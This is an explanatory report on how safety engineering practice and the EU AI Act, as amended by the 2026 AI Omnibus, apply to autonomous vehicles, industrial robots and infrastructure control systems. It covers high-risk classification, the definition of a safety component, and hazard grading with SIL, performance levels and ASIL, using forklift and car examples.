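# Assuring the safety of autonomous vehicles, industrial robots and critical infrastructure under the EU AI Act

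## How safety engineers and the AI Act think about risk

Safety assurance is the part of engineering that uses evidence to show that a machine or installation is safe enough for its intended use. It applies to driverless cars, robots that work beside people and the control systems of power grids, in all of which AI now makes some safety-relevant decisions. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs such systems across the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended it in July 2026. The Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risk, test, keep documents and monitor their products in use. Safety engineers already do most of this, under other names and with somewhat different assumptions.

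Safety engineers developed their methods in response to accidents. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes the history of steamboat boiler explosions. The first known explosion was in 1816, and by 1848 there had been 233 reported explosions, which killed 2,562 people. Lawmakers made the owner or the captain responsible, but the accidents continued because owners and captains did not know how to prevent them. Losses fell sharply only after engineers had worked out why boilers burst and authorities enforced standards for building and running them, almost a century after the first explosion.

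### Harm, hazard and risk

An automatic garage door can cause harm, which means injury or damage, by crushing a hand or denting a car. A hazard is a possible source of harm, here the closing door. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, defines "hazard" the same way and applies the term to substances, processes and premises as well as products. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, so the same door carries more risk in a house with small children than in a locked depot. If the maker fits a light beam across the opening and the door reverses when something breaks the beam, the risk falls, but a cat lying below the beam can still get hurt, and so can a child if the sensor fails. The risk that remains after protective measures is called residual risk.

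The AI Act and safety engineers define risk in almost the same words. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, takes its definition from a 1999 guide for people who write safety standards. The definition in Article 3 of the Act differs from it only by one "the" and one "an". Article 9 requires providers to reach an acceptable residual risk for each hazard and for the system as a whole. But Article 3 does not define harm, hazard or residual risk, so readers have to take those meanings from engineering.

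How to combine likelihood and severity is a further choice. A white paper from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), breaks risk into three questions, which ask what could go wrong, how probable that is and how bad the results would be. Each answer to the first question is a scenario. If scenario *i* happens *f* times a year and does an amount of damage *c*, analysts usually weight the damage by the frequency and add up:

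R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

Suppose that garage doors crush a hand once in every thousand door-years and kill someone once in every ten million. To add the two risks, the analyst has to decide how many crushed hands equal one death. If one death counts as much as ten thousand crushed hands, the two scenarios contribute equally to the total, and if it counts as less, the hand injuries contribute more. That choice is a value judgement, even though the formula looks objective. The sum also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of.

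### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

The last point explains a distinction that comes from American nuclear regulation. Regulators wrote most US reactor rules without such calculations. They chose a set of accidents that a plant had to withstand, called design basis events, and required equipment that could prevent or contain them, with ample engineering margins. They considered likelihood only implicitly, when choosing the accidents. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first systematic attempt to quantify accident probabilities at reactors. In 1995 the NRC committed to using probabilistic assessment more widely, as a complement to the older method, and the 1999 white paper then defined the terms.

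Regulators taking a risk-based approach decide solely on the numerical result of a risk assessment. In a risk-informed approach, they weigh that result with other engineering judgement, including safety margins and defence in depth, the use of successive layers of protection so that safety never depends wholly on one. The NRC declined to endorse the risk-based approach for reactors because of uncertainties in the estimates, including whether they are complete. A forgotten scenario adds nothing to the estimated risk, but a margin or a second layer may still work when that scenario occurs. In the garage example, a maker who calculates that the light beam almost never fails could argue for leaving out the clutch that limits the motor's force. A risk-informed designer would be inclined to keep the clutch because it also protects against scenarios missing from the calculation, such as the one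 involving the cat.

The NRC expected risk-informed regulation to remove needless conservatism from some rules and to expose others that were too lax, so it is not simply the more cautious of the two approaches. The NRC also did not object to using probabilistic calculations to show that a facility stays within a set limit, such as a radiation dose.

The European Commission also uses the word "risk-based", but in a different sense. Its *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Legislators sorted uses of AI into these levels in advance and attached rules to each, so no numerical estimate decides which rules apply. For high-risk uses, the Act is closer to what the NRC called risk-informed. Providers must estimate risks and judge the risk that remains, but they must also supply logs, documentation and human oversight, however low their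 estimate is.

### The assurance cycle

Safety engineers work in a loop. They define how the system will be used, find the hazards, reduce the risk, verify the result, argue that the system is safe enough and monitor it in service. They then use what they learn to revisit earlier steps.

McGeorge and Glomsrud, who work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, applied this kind of reasoning to an autonomous ferry. They define the ferry's use through what software engineers call a contract, a pair (A, G) in which the system guarantees G whenever the assumptions A hold. The main guarantee is that the ferry keeps a safe minimum distance from obstacles, and one assumption behind it is that the operator has loaded a valid route. Finding hazards then means asking how the guarantee could fail even if every assumption were true, and how an assumption could be false.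 The second question matters as much as the first, because the navigation program can work exactly as specified and the ferry can still hit an obstacle if the program's obstacle data are wrong.

To reduce risk, designers first try to remove the hazard or shrink it through design. They then add protective devices, and finally provide users with information and training. Article 9 of the Act follows the same order. Engineers reassess the risk after each measure because a protective device can introduce a new hazard. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the later edition of the guide that supplied the definition of risk, therefore treats assessment and reduction as an iterative process that aims for tolerable risk.

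Verification means collecting evidence through tests, analysis and simulation. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes assurance in general as stating requirements and assumptions, then verifying that the system works correctly at each point in time, given those assumptions. When observations contradict an assumption, developers can narrow the system's scope until the assumption holds again, or change the system so that it no longer depends on that assumption. They then write an argument that links claims about safety to the evidence for them, often in a document called a safety case. Once the system is in service, they monitor it to check whether the assumptions hold in practice. Here too the Act matches engineering practice, because Article 9 requires a "continuous iterative process" that runs over the system's whole life and includes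 data gathered after sale.

The most important assumptions about an automated vehicle or similar machine make up its operational design domain, the set of conditions its designers built it for. These include road type, weather, light, speed and sometimes a particular city. A shuttle's domain might be limited to mapped streets, speeds below 40 km/h and weather without snow. Evidence of safety applies only within the domain, and a maker can often make the system safer more cheaply by narrowing the domain than by improving the software.

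The nearest legal equivalent is the "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. Two differences can create problems for a maker who relies on a narrow domain. Advertising and sales statements help define the intended purpose, along with the instructions and the technical file, so a brochure that shows the shuttle in snow may widen the purpose beyond what the engineers tested. Providers must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, so they have to address cases where drivers or operators will predictably switch the system on outside its domain.

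### The AI Act as product-safety law

European product-safety law puts duties on whoever sells a product, mostly before the sale. The AI Act follows that model for high-risk systems. It centres on the provider, who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that sells a camera system for halting a robot when a worker comes close is a provider, and the factory that runs it is a deployer. A grid operator that builds a control system for its own use is both.

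Article 6 settles which systems count as high-risk, and their obligations begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The requirements also reach cars, machines and infrastructure by different legal routes. Where they apply in full, a provider must do the following:

- Under Article 9, on risk management, run a documented process over the system's whole life to find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
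- Under Article 10, on data, develop and test the system with data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting of use.
- Under Article 11, on documentation, draw up a technical file before sale that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date.
- Under Article 12, on logs, build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Under Article 13, on information, make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions for use.
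- Under Article 14, on human oversight, design the system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it.
- Under Article 15, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it.
- Under Article 17, on quality management, keep written procedures for all of this, including monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

Article 13 sets out what the provider must tell the deployer. In engineering terms, the provider passes on its guarantees and the assumptions behind them. The instructions must include the provider's contact details, the intended purpose, and the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the deployer can expect. They must also describe the circumstances that could lower those levels, and any known or foreseeable situation, including misuse, that could endanger people or their rights. For the camera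 system in the factory, the provider would give the detection rate, explain that steam or low light reduces it, and warn what happens if someone moves the camera.

Where relevant, the instructions also include specifications for the input data or information about the training and test data, the system's performance for particular groups of people, and information to help explain and interpret its output. They cover any changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of the first conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements. They also set out the human oversight measures, the computing hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime, its maintenance schedule with software updates, and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. Article 13 requires the provider to give this information to the deployer, but not to the worker beside the robot or the pedestrian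 in front of the car, who depend on the deployer to read the instructions and act on them.

### One set of requirements for every high-risk system

Engineering standards require a safety function whose failure could kill several people to be more dependable than one whose failure would cause a minor injury. They express the difference in integrity levels, each with its own demands on design and evidence. The AI Act does not grade high-risk systems this way, and under Article 8 they all have to meet the same section of requirements, whether they stop a robot arm or sort job applications.

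Some of the Act's provisions do adjust to circumstances. Providers apply the requirements in light of the intended purpose and the state of the art, and Article 14 ties oversight to the system's risks and autonomy. Article 17 scales quality management to the size of the provider's organisation, though firms of every size must maintain the required level of rigour and protection. Size is a poor proxy for danger, since a small firm can build the emergency stop for a very large machine. The AI Omnibus also added Article 2(13), shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where certain requirements may be limited because listed product laws already protect people at least as well. This provision deals with overlap between laws and does not create grades of danger.

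The main thing providers lack without grades is a statement of how much is enough. The NRC uses the example of a skydiver to explain rules that set a result but leave the method open. The parachute must open above 5,000 feet, by whatever device the skydiver prefers. The Act gives providers similar freedom over method but seldom sets a measurable result. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 requires testing against predefined thresholds but does not set them. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that create a presumption of compliance, are supposed to help fill this gap. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management.

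Some safety engineers would not want the Act to copy integrity levels. McGeorge and Glomsrud deliberately avoid them because such schemes use past experience to prescribe how much rigour each level needs, and they think technology and its uses now change too fast for that experience to be good evidence. They prefer to assess the strength of each safety argument directly. Their objection is a serious one for AI, where the record of past failures is short. But an integrity level gives a supplier and an inspector the same target before work starts, while direct assessment depends on finding people competent to judge the argument.

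The Act also covers more kinds of harm than engineering standards do. The standards mainly deal with injury and damage, while Article 9 also covers risks to fundamental rights, and violations of rights are hard to include in a sum of frequencies and consequences. A proposal by Koopman and Widen, which McGeorge and Glomsrud adopt, may suit rights better. It treats safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy, with sufficient risk reduction as only one of them. Their example is a robotaxi that obstructs emergency services. It may be safe for its passengers and everyone nearby but still break a constraint that the city has good reason to impose.

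A single defect can cause both kinds of harm. If a vehicle's camera system detects people with darker skin less reliably, a safety engineer sees a higher chance of a collision and a lawyer sees discrimination. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to either.

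## When the AI Act treats a safety system as high-risk

The bias rules in Article 10 are among the Act's requirements that bind a provider only if its system is high-risk. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can qualify. The first covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The second covers AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications and running an electricity grid.

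### Working through Article 6

Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of the national authorities that police products on sale. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for comment on 19 May, explain how the Commission thinks they should go about it. The provider of a camera system that halts a robot when a worker comes close would ask four questions:

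1. Is it an AI system? Under Article 3, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A trained person detector does this and a light beam wired to a relay does not, so the Act can cover the camera and leave out a beam that does the same job.
2. Is it a safety component of a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or a product under such a law in its own right? The Commission gives almost exactly this camera as an example of a safety component in machinery. The answer would be the same if the firm supplied the software as an update, an add-on or a remote service.
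3. Does that product need a third-party conformity assessment? If so, the system is high-risk by the product route.
4. If not, does Annex III list its use? If it does, the system is high-risk by the listed-use route, unless the provider can show under Article 6(3) that it poses no significant risk.

Several product laws complicate the third question by letting manufacturers avoid outside assessment in some cases. EU law has a common set of assessment procedures, called modules A to H. In module A, meant for simple, low-risk products, the manufacturer does the assessment itself. Nearly all the others involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Some laws, including those on toys and machinery, allow module A for certain products only if the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements.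 The European Commission treats such products as needing third-party assessment even when the manufacturer chooses module A. It reasons that legislators singled them out for extra scrutiny, and that a manufacturer should not be able to change a system's risk class by choosing a different procedure.

Under Article 43(3), as amended by the AI Omnibus, a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body. A manufacturer that has the option of self-assessment can still use it, but only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements. The only harmonised standard published so far, on quality management, is not enough to meet this condition. Under the new Article 6(1c), outside assessments unrelated to health and safety do not count. If a smart thermostat needs one solely because its transmitter might interfere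 with other radio users, the product route to high-risk classification does not apply.

The European Commission warns providers against vague sales material because a system's classification depends largely on its intended purpose. If a firm presents a vision system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the brochure shows the system guarding a robot. Buyers can also change a system's classification by giving it a new purpose. For example, a water company that buys a demand-forecasting tool and then uses it to control emergency shut-off valves may take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

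### The two sections of Annex I

Annex I divides the product laws into two sections. The Act applies directly to products covered by Section A, such as lifts, toys, pressure equipment and medical devices. The provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law, and the Act's requirements become part of that assessment.

Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and, since July 2026, machinery. Very little of the Act applies directly to these products. Under Article 2(2), in the European Union's amended version, the following provisions do:

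- Article 6(1), which classifies systems as high-risk.
- Article 60a, under which member states may allow tests in real-world conditions.
- Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws, chiefly so that the Commission takes the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for these products.

Articles 57 to 59 cover regulatory sandboxes, in which firms develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. These articles apply to Section B products only to the extent that the law governing those products has incorporated the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

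A driverless car can therefore contain a high-risk AI system without Articles 9 to 15 applying directly to its maker. The maker's duties depend on what the Commission writes into vehicle law. Infrastructure is treated differently because Annex III covers it.

| System | Place in the Act | How the requirements reach it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Annex I, Section B | Through vehicle law, as the Commission adds them | No date set |
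| Industrial robot | Annex I, Section B (Section A until July 2026) | Through additions to the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Safety system in a power grid or waterworks | Annex III | Directly | From 2 December 2027 |

Autonomous vehicles, industrial robots and critical infrastructure are not now in Section A of Annex I, although some equipment in industrial plants is. The European Commission's examples include an AI system that shuts equipment down when it detects dangerous gas concentrations, and one that predicts runaway pressure and triggers protective measures.

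The new paragraphs (1a) to (1c), which limit what counts under Article 6(1), probably apply to Section B products such as cars and machines, though no court has yet decided this. Article 2(2) lists Article 6(1) but not the new paragraphs, so a literal reading would mean that the limits do not apply to these products. But the list also omits Article 3, whose definitions are needed to apply Article 6(1), and paragraph (1a) is expressly written for the purposes of paragraph 1.

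### What counts as a safety component

Before July 2026, Article 3(14) classed a component as a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function (the purpose test) or if its failure or malfunction endangered the health and safety of persons or property (the failure test). The European Union kept both tests and added a definition of "safety function", under which a component has one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. The legislators said the old wording left providers unsure about their legal position and could make too many systems high-risk.

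A provider has considerable control over the purpose test because it states the purpose itself. It has less control over the failure test, which relies on evidence from the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail. The European Commission's examples show why the Act needs both tests. A lift maker may use AI to time the doors so that passengers move efficiently, and a car maker may sell lane assistance as a way to improve the driving experience. Both systems can be safety components regardless of these purposes, because if they fail, the doors could close on someone or the car could steer into a collision.

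The draft guidelines use "failure" broadly, to include missed detections, false alarms, late outputs and gradual drift in performance, as well as complete loss of function. The danger must be more than theoretical, and inconvenience or financial loss alone does not count. The European Commission does not say how probable or severe the danger must be, so an engineer who has estimated one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation cannot tell from the draft whether a system qualifies as a safety component. The engineer cannot rely on the definitions of that term in product laws either, because the Commission treats the Act's definition as independent of them.

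### How much the new exclusion excludes

Under the new Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) makes an exception for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's draft guidelines, written for the old definition, contain two heating examples that help show how much difference these two rules make.

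The first is a combustion optimiser, which adjusts how a household gas appliance burns fuel to save energy. If the appliance's design allows a fault in the AI to lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion, the optimiser meets the old failure test. Under the new rules, (1b) still covers it even if (1a) excludes it as performance optimisation.

The other example is a heating scheduler that learns a household's habits and turns the heating down to save energy. If the worst result of a fault is a cold room or a higher bill, the scheduler met neither of the old tests and is still outside the definition. The new paragraphs change nothing in either case. Where people could get hurt, (1b) restores nearly everything that (1a) might remove.

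Damage to property may be an exception. The failure test in Article 3(14) covers property, but (1b) mentions only health and safety. If the scheduler switches off the heating in an empty house during a hard frost, the pipes can burst. Because that fault endangers property, the scheduler arguably met the old definition. It may now fall under (1a) as a convenience feature, with nothing in (1b) to bring it back. A court could still bring it back by deciding that burst pipes are a safety matter, since the scheduler's use would then not be solely "non-safety related". The question matters more to utilities than to households, because a control fault can wreck a transformer with nobody nearby.

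The wording also differs in that the Commission's draft refers to failures that "could" endanger people, while (1b) covers those that "would". If one combustion fault in a thousand produces carbon monoxide, a combustion fault clearly could endanger a family, but it is less clear that it would.

Whether the AI is high-risk also depends on the rest of the appliance. If a separate cut-off without AI reliably stops the burner before carbon monoxide builds up, the maker can argue that a fault in the optimiser endangers nobody. This gives makers who want to avoid the high-risk class a reason to add conventional protection around the AI, which most safety engineers would welcome. The draft does not specify how dependable that protection would have to be.

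The union federation industriAll Europe, which covers mining, manufacturing and energy, warned in *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) that narrowing the definition further could amount to "de facto deregulation". It sent the letter to the Parliament's lead negotiator on 6 May. After the deal, the federation said that the compromise confirmed many of its concerns.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue the case of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake when a collision is imminent. The AI misses a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. No record shows what went wrong, so nobody can tell whether the cause was a bad sensor, poor training data or a flaw in the AI. Ståhl and Romani fear that narrowing the definition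 of "safety component" any further could take such braking systems out of the high-risk class.

The wording legislators adopted does not do so. Emergency braking exists to prevent injury, so it meets the purpose test, and a maker who relabelled it as driver assistance would still face the failure test. The Act's direct rules on data and logs do not apply to the forklift's maker, but that is because machinery has moved to Section B. Ståhl and Romani also object to that move, and their case there is stronger because the Commission has until August 2028 to add matching rules to the machinery regulation.

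### The status of the guidelines

The Act required the Commission to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), from the legal newsletter datalawgy. The draft came out more than three months late. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a note from the law firm William Fry, gives 23 June as the end of the consultation. No final version had appeared by early December.

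The draft predates the final Omnibus, so the Commission will have to revise it before adopting it. It gives outdated versions of the definition of a safety component, the list of articles that apply to Section B products and the cut-off date for systems already on sale. Even the final version will not be binding, as the Commission acknowledges, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

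### Dates, and systems already on the market

The obligations for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than legislators first planned. Those for Annex I systems begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Under Article 111(2), a system that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the requirements unless its design later changes significantly. Recital 39 of the Omnibus, part of the preamble that explains the law, applies this exemption by type and model. A firm that lawfully sells one unit of a grid controller in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical units for years without new certification. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Article 111(2) does not mention type or model, so a court could in principle read it more narrowly.

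This exemption could give makers a commercial reason to leave known weaknesses unfixed. When a detector misses people in certain conditions, engineers usually collect examples of those conditions and retrain it. But retraining might count as a significant change in design, which would make every requirement apply at once.

### Limiting duplicate duties

Makers of Section A products have to comply with both the Act and a product law, and the two sometimes overlap. Article 2(13) gives the Commission a new power to limit these overlaps, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. The power covers duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. For instance, if the law on lifts required a risk analysis as thorough as the one in Article 9, the Commission could excuse lift makers from doing a second one.

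The Commission will set these limits through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under powers granted by legislators. Parliament or the Council can block each act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The power does not help makers of cars or machines, which are regulated by laws in Section B, or suppliers whose systems are high-risk only because of Annex III.

Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) already reduce duplication by letting a manufacturer add AI risks to the risk and quality management it runs under a product law. industriAll Europe cited the Act's existing mechanisms as a reason to leave machinery in Section A. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidance on how to use them.

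### The argument over the delay

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, links the proposal to delays in publishing standards and naming national authorities. The European Union gives the same reasons in the final text. Legislators argued that without standards, guidance and working authorities, providers would face much higher costs than expected, and that postponement would not lower the level of protection. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, according to the European Parliament's research service.

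Industry and politics also contributed to the delay. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high-risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025) described the wider package as an attempt to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive. A Commission official told reporters that "simplification is not deregulation".

Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), considers the Act too demanding but still thinks the delay solves little, because it gives "everyone more time to remain uncertain". She objects that the standards have to serve fields as different as healthcare and law enforcement, so a standard that works in one may be nearly meaningless in another. She also points out that few notified bodies are competent to assess a product under several laws at once. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, by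 contrast, objects in *The AI Omnibus* that legislators rolled back safeguards before they had begun to apply.

Another objection concerns the reasons for the delay. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, notes that standards are voluntary and a provider can show compliance in other ways, so the Act could legally have applied without them. But it needs national authorities to enforce it, so Caroli puts more weight on the member states' lateness. The ETUC made a related point about machinery in *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, a notice on the website of the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC: notified bodies can gain accreditation even without harmonised standards.

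Caroli is right about the law, but a provider without a standard is in a difficult position. To show that a grid controller is "appropriately" robust, it would have to choose its own measure and hope that the authority accepted it. The shortage of notified bodies is a weaker excuse for delay in the case of infrastructure. According to the Omnibus, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that currently involve such bodies, so suppliers to power and water companies would not have been waiting for one. They are waiting for standards and national authorities, and the new dates are fixed whether or not these are ready.

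## Finding hazards and grading them

The maker of a high-risk safety system has to work out how it could hurt someone before choosing any protection, whichever route makes the system high-risk. A driverless forklift, for example, is simple enough to analyse by hand. It carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk, and it has a camera, a model trained to detect people, a controller and brakes. Its main safety function is to stop for people.

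### Hazard analysis and Article 9(2)

Analysts start with the machine's limits: where it runs, what it carries, who will be nearby and how long it has to last. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers, does this for a paper-cutting guillotine with a life of about 20 years. Parts wear over that time, as a forklift's brakes do, and the blade can take longer to stop, so the machine has to detect the overrun and shut itself down.

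Next the analysts look for hazards, usually as a team and with a list of prompts. The classic method is HAZOP, which *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes as structured team brainstorming from the 1960s. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), a study of driverless vehicles in a depot, applies four guide words to each function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. For the forklift's brakes, "loss of function" means that the truck does not stop, while "more than intended" means that it stops so hard that the load slides off the forks. A team thinking only about collisions could easily miss the second hazard.

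The depot study found eight hazards this way and then combined them with situations, which differed in vehicle speed and in whether the depot restricted access on foot. Below 10 mph a vehicle could stop within 10 metres and would hit someone with little force, while an impact at 25 mph could kill. Engineers grade each combination of a hazard and a situation, which is called a hazardous event.

Article 9(2) of the Act follows a similar order in the European Commission's online text. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must then estimate and evaluate the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, evaluate any further risks that monitoring after sale reveals, and adopt measures to address the risks it has identified.

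The wording leaves a gap, because the duty to adopt measures refers only to risks from intended use. Suppose workers hang a coat over the forklift's camera because the truck keeps stopping for no apparent reason. On a literal reading, the provider would have to evaluate that risk but not reduce it. The European Commission's *Recital 65*, in the preamble, closes the gap by covering measures against foreseeable misuse as well. Machinery engineers have a more practical rule in the current standard for machine controls. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), designers should minimise people's motivation to defeat a safety function. The forklift's designer should therefore find out why it stops so often.

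Article 9(3) is harder to reconcile with engineering practice because it limits the whole process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. An engineer would also list hazards that no one can reduce, since a severe one may be the best reason not to sell the machine.

### Three ways to grade a safety function

Integrity levels, the grades that engineers give to safety functions, differ between industries. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 13849-1, for machinery, has five performance levels, PL a to PL e. ISO 26262, for cars, has four automotive levels, ASIL A to ASIL D.

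The machinery and general schemes use the same measure for functions that operate continuously or more than once a year, the average number of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that stops the safety function from working when someone needs it. Hauke and colleagues set the two scales side by side:

| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
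| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 |

Process plants often have safety functions that go years without a demand, and IEC 61508 grades these by failures per demand instead. SIL 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Suppose pressure in a vessel would rise too far once in 10 years, and the operator can tolerate a burst once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which falls within SIL 2. Engineers can also determine the SIL with a decision tree whose inputs are the consequence, people's exposure, their chance of escape and how often the event would occur without protection.

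These rates describe only random failures, such as a relay that sticks or a chip that burns out. Systematic faults, such as a wrong specification or a software bug, are present from the start and stay until someone corrects them. Hauke and colleagues warn that even excellent failure figures are no help if designers neglect systematic faults. All three standards therefore also prescribe how to design, review and test, with stricter demands at higher grades.

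### Grading the forklift

The machinery standard has a decision tree with three questions. The engineer answers them as if the safety function did not exist:

- Severity: would the injury normally heal (S1), or would it be irreversible or fatal (S2)?
- Frequency: are people in the danger zone seldom and briefly (F1), or often or for long periods (F2)?
- Possibility of avoidance: could a person get out of the way under some conditions (P1), or hardly ever (P2)?

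The lowest answers, S1, F1 and P1, lead to PL a. Changing F or P to its higher value raises the grade by one level, and changing S raises it by two, so S2, F2 and P2 lead to PL e.

Hauke and colleagues grade a driverless transport vehicle much like the forklift. It may carry a load of several tonnes, so a collision at full speed would probably cause irreversible injury (S2). People walk freely along its routes (F2). It travels at only 3 to 5 km/h, so a pedestrian can generally step aside (P1). These grades give PL d, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

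A forklift running day and night would take about 114 years to reach a million hours. A fleet of a thousand, each just within the limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, would have almost nine such failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires someone to be in the way before the fault is detected.

If people seldom enter the aisle, F2 becomes F1 and the grade falls to PL c, which allows up to three dangerous failures in a million hours. Entry counts as seldom if it happens no more than once every 15 minutes and people are exposed for no more than a twentieth of the operating time. In an eight-hour shift, 30 visits of 45 seconds each would qualify.

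The layout of the aisle can cancel that reduction. DGUV explains that the 2023 edition lists five factors for judging avoidance, and that any one of three is enough for P2: the danger develops too fast, there is no room to escape, or people cannot perceive the danger. The operator's skill and the complexity of the task count only when combined with other factors. If racks on both sides leave no room to step aside, the forklift rates P2. A busy aisle then needs PL e, and a quiet one needs PL d, which is also the grade for a busy aisle with room to move.

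Designers can take off one more level if a hazardous event is unlikely, but since 2023 they have had to justify and document that decision. A good accident record on similar machines is weak support for the reduction. Hauke and colleagues point out that a low number of accidents does not prove that the machines have more protection than they need, since that protection may be what prevented accidents.

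The maker of a driverless forklift would look first at the standard for that type of machine, because the decision tree is for cases where no such standard sets the level. Hauke and colleagues checked their PL d against EN 1525, which set the same level. ISO 3691-4 has since replaced EN 1525 (BSI, *Industrial trucks*, 2020) and is now under revision, with a 2026 draft listed (EVS, *prEN ISO 3691-4*, 2026). The testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) derives the performance levels for these trucks, including the one for detecting people, from the hazards listed in ISO 3691-4.

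The grade applies only to the function as described. According to *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), the 2020 edition requires a truck to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, but expressly excludes a person who steps into its path. The requirement therefore doesn't cover the European trade unions' example of a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and a forklift could fully meet PL d and still hit that colleague.

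### The same hazard in a car

For cars, ISO 26262 grades a hazardous event by its severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3), which is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. The standard combines these ratings in a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the sum is lower or any rating is zero, the event needs no ASIL.

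Suppose a car that steers and brakes itself is driving through a town, and a fault stops it braking for a pedestrian. The pedestrian could die (S3), and the car spends more than a tenth of its driving time near pedestrians (E4). With an attentive driver ready at the pedal, the collision would probably be avoided in at least nine cases out of ten (C2). The three ratings add up to 9, which gives a grade of ASIL C. Without the driver, controllability becomes C3 and the grade rises to ASIL D. On roads where the driverless car is near pedestrians less than one per cent of the time, exposure falls to E2 and the grade to ASIL B.

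ISO 26262 also sets targets of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour for ASIL D and fewer than 10⁻⁷ for ASIL C. It only recommends the ASIL C figure for ASIL B, and gives none for ASIL A. The limit for the driverless car's braking function is therefore a hundred times stricter than the forklift's at PL d, largely because the forklift moves slowly enough for people to get out of its way.

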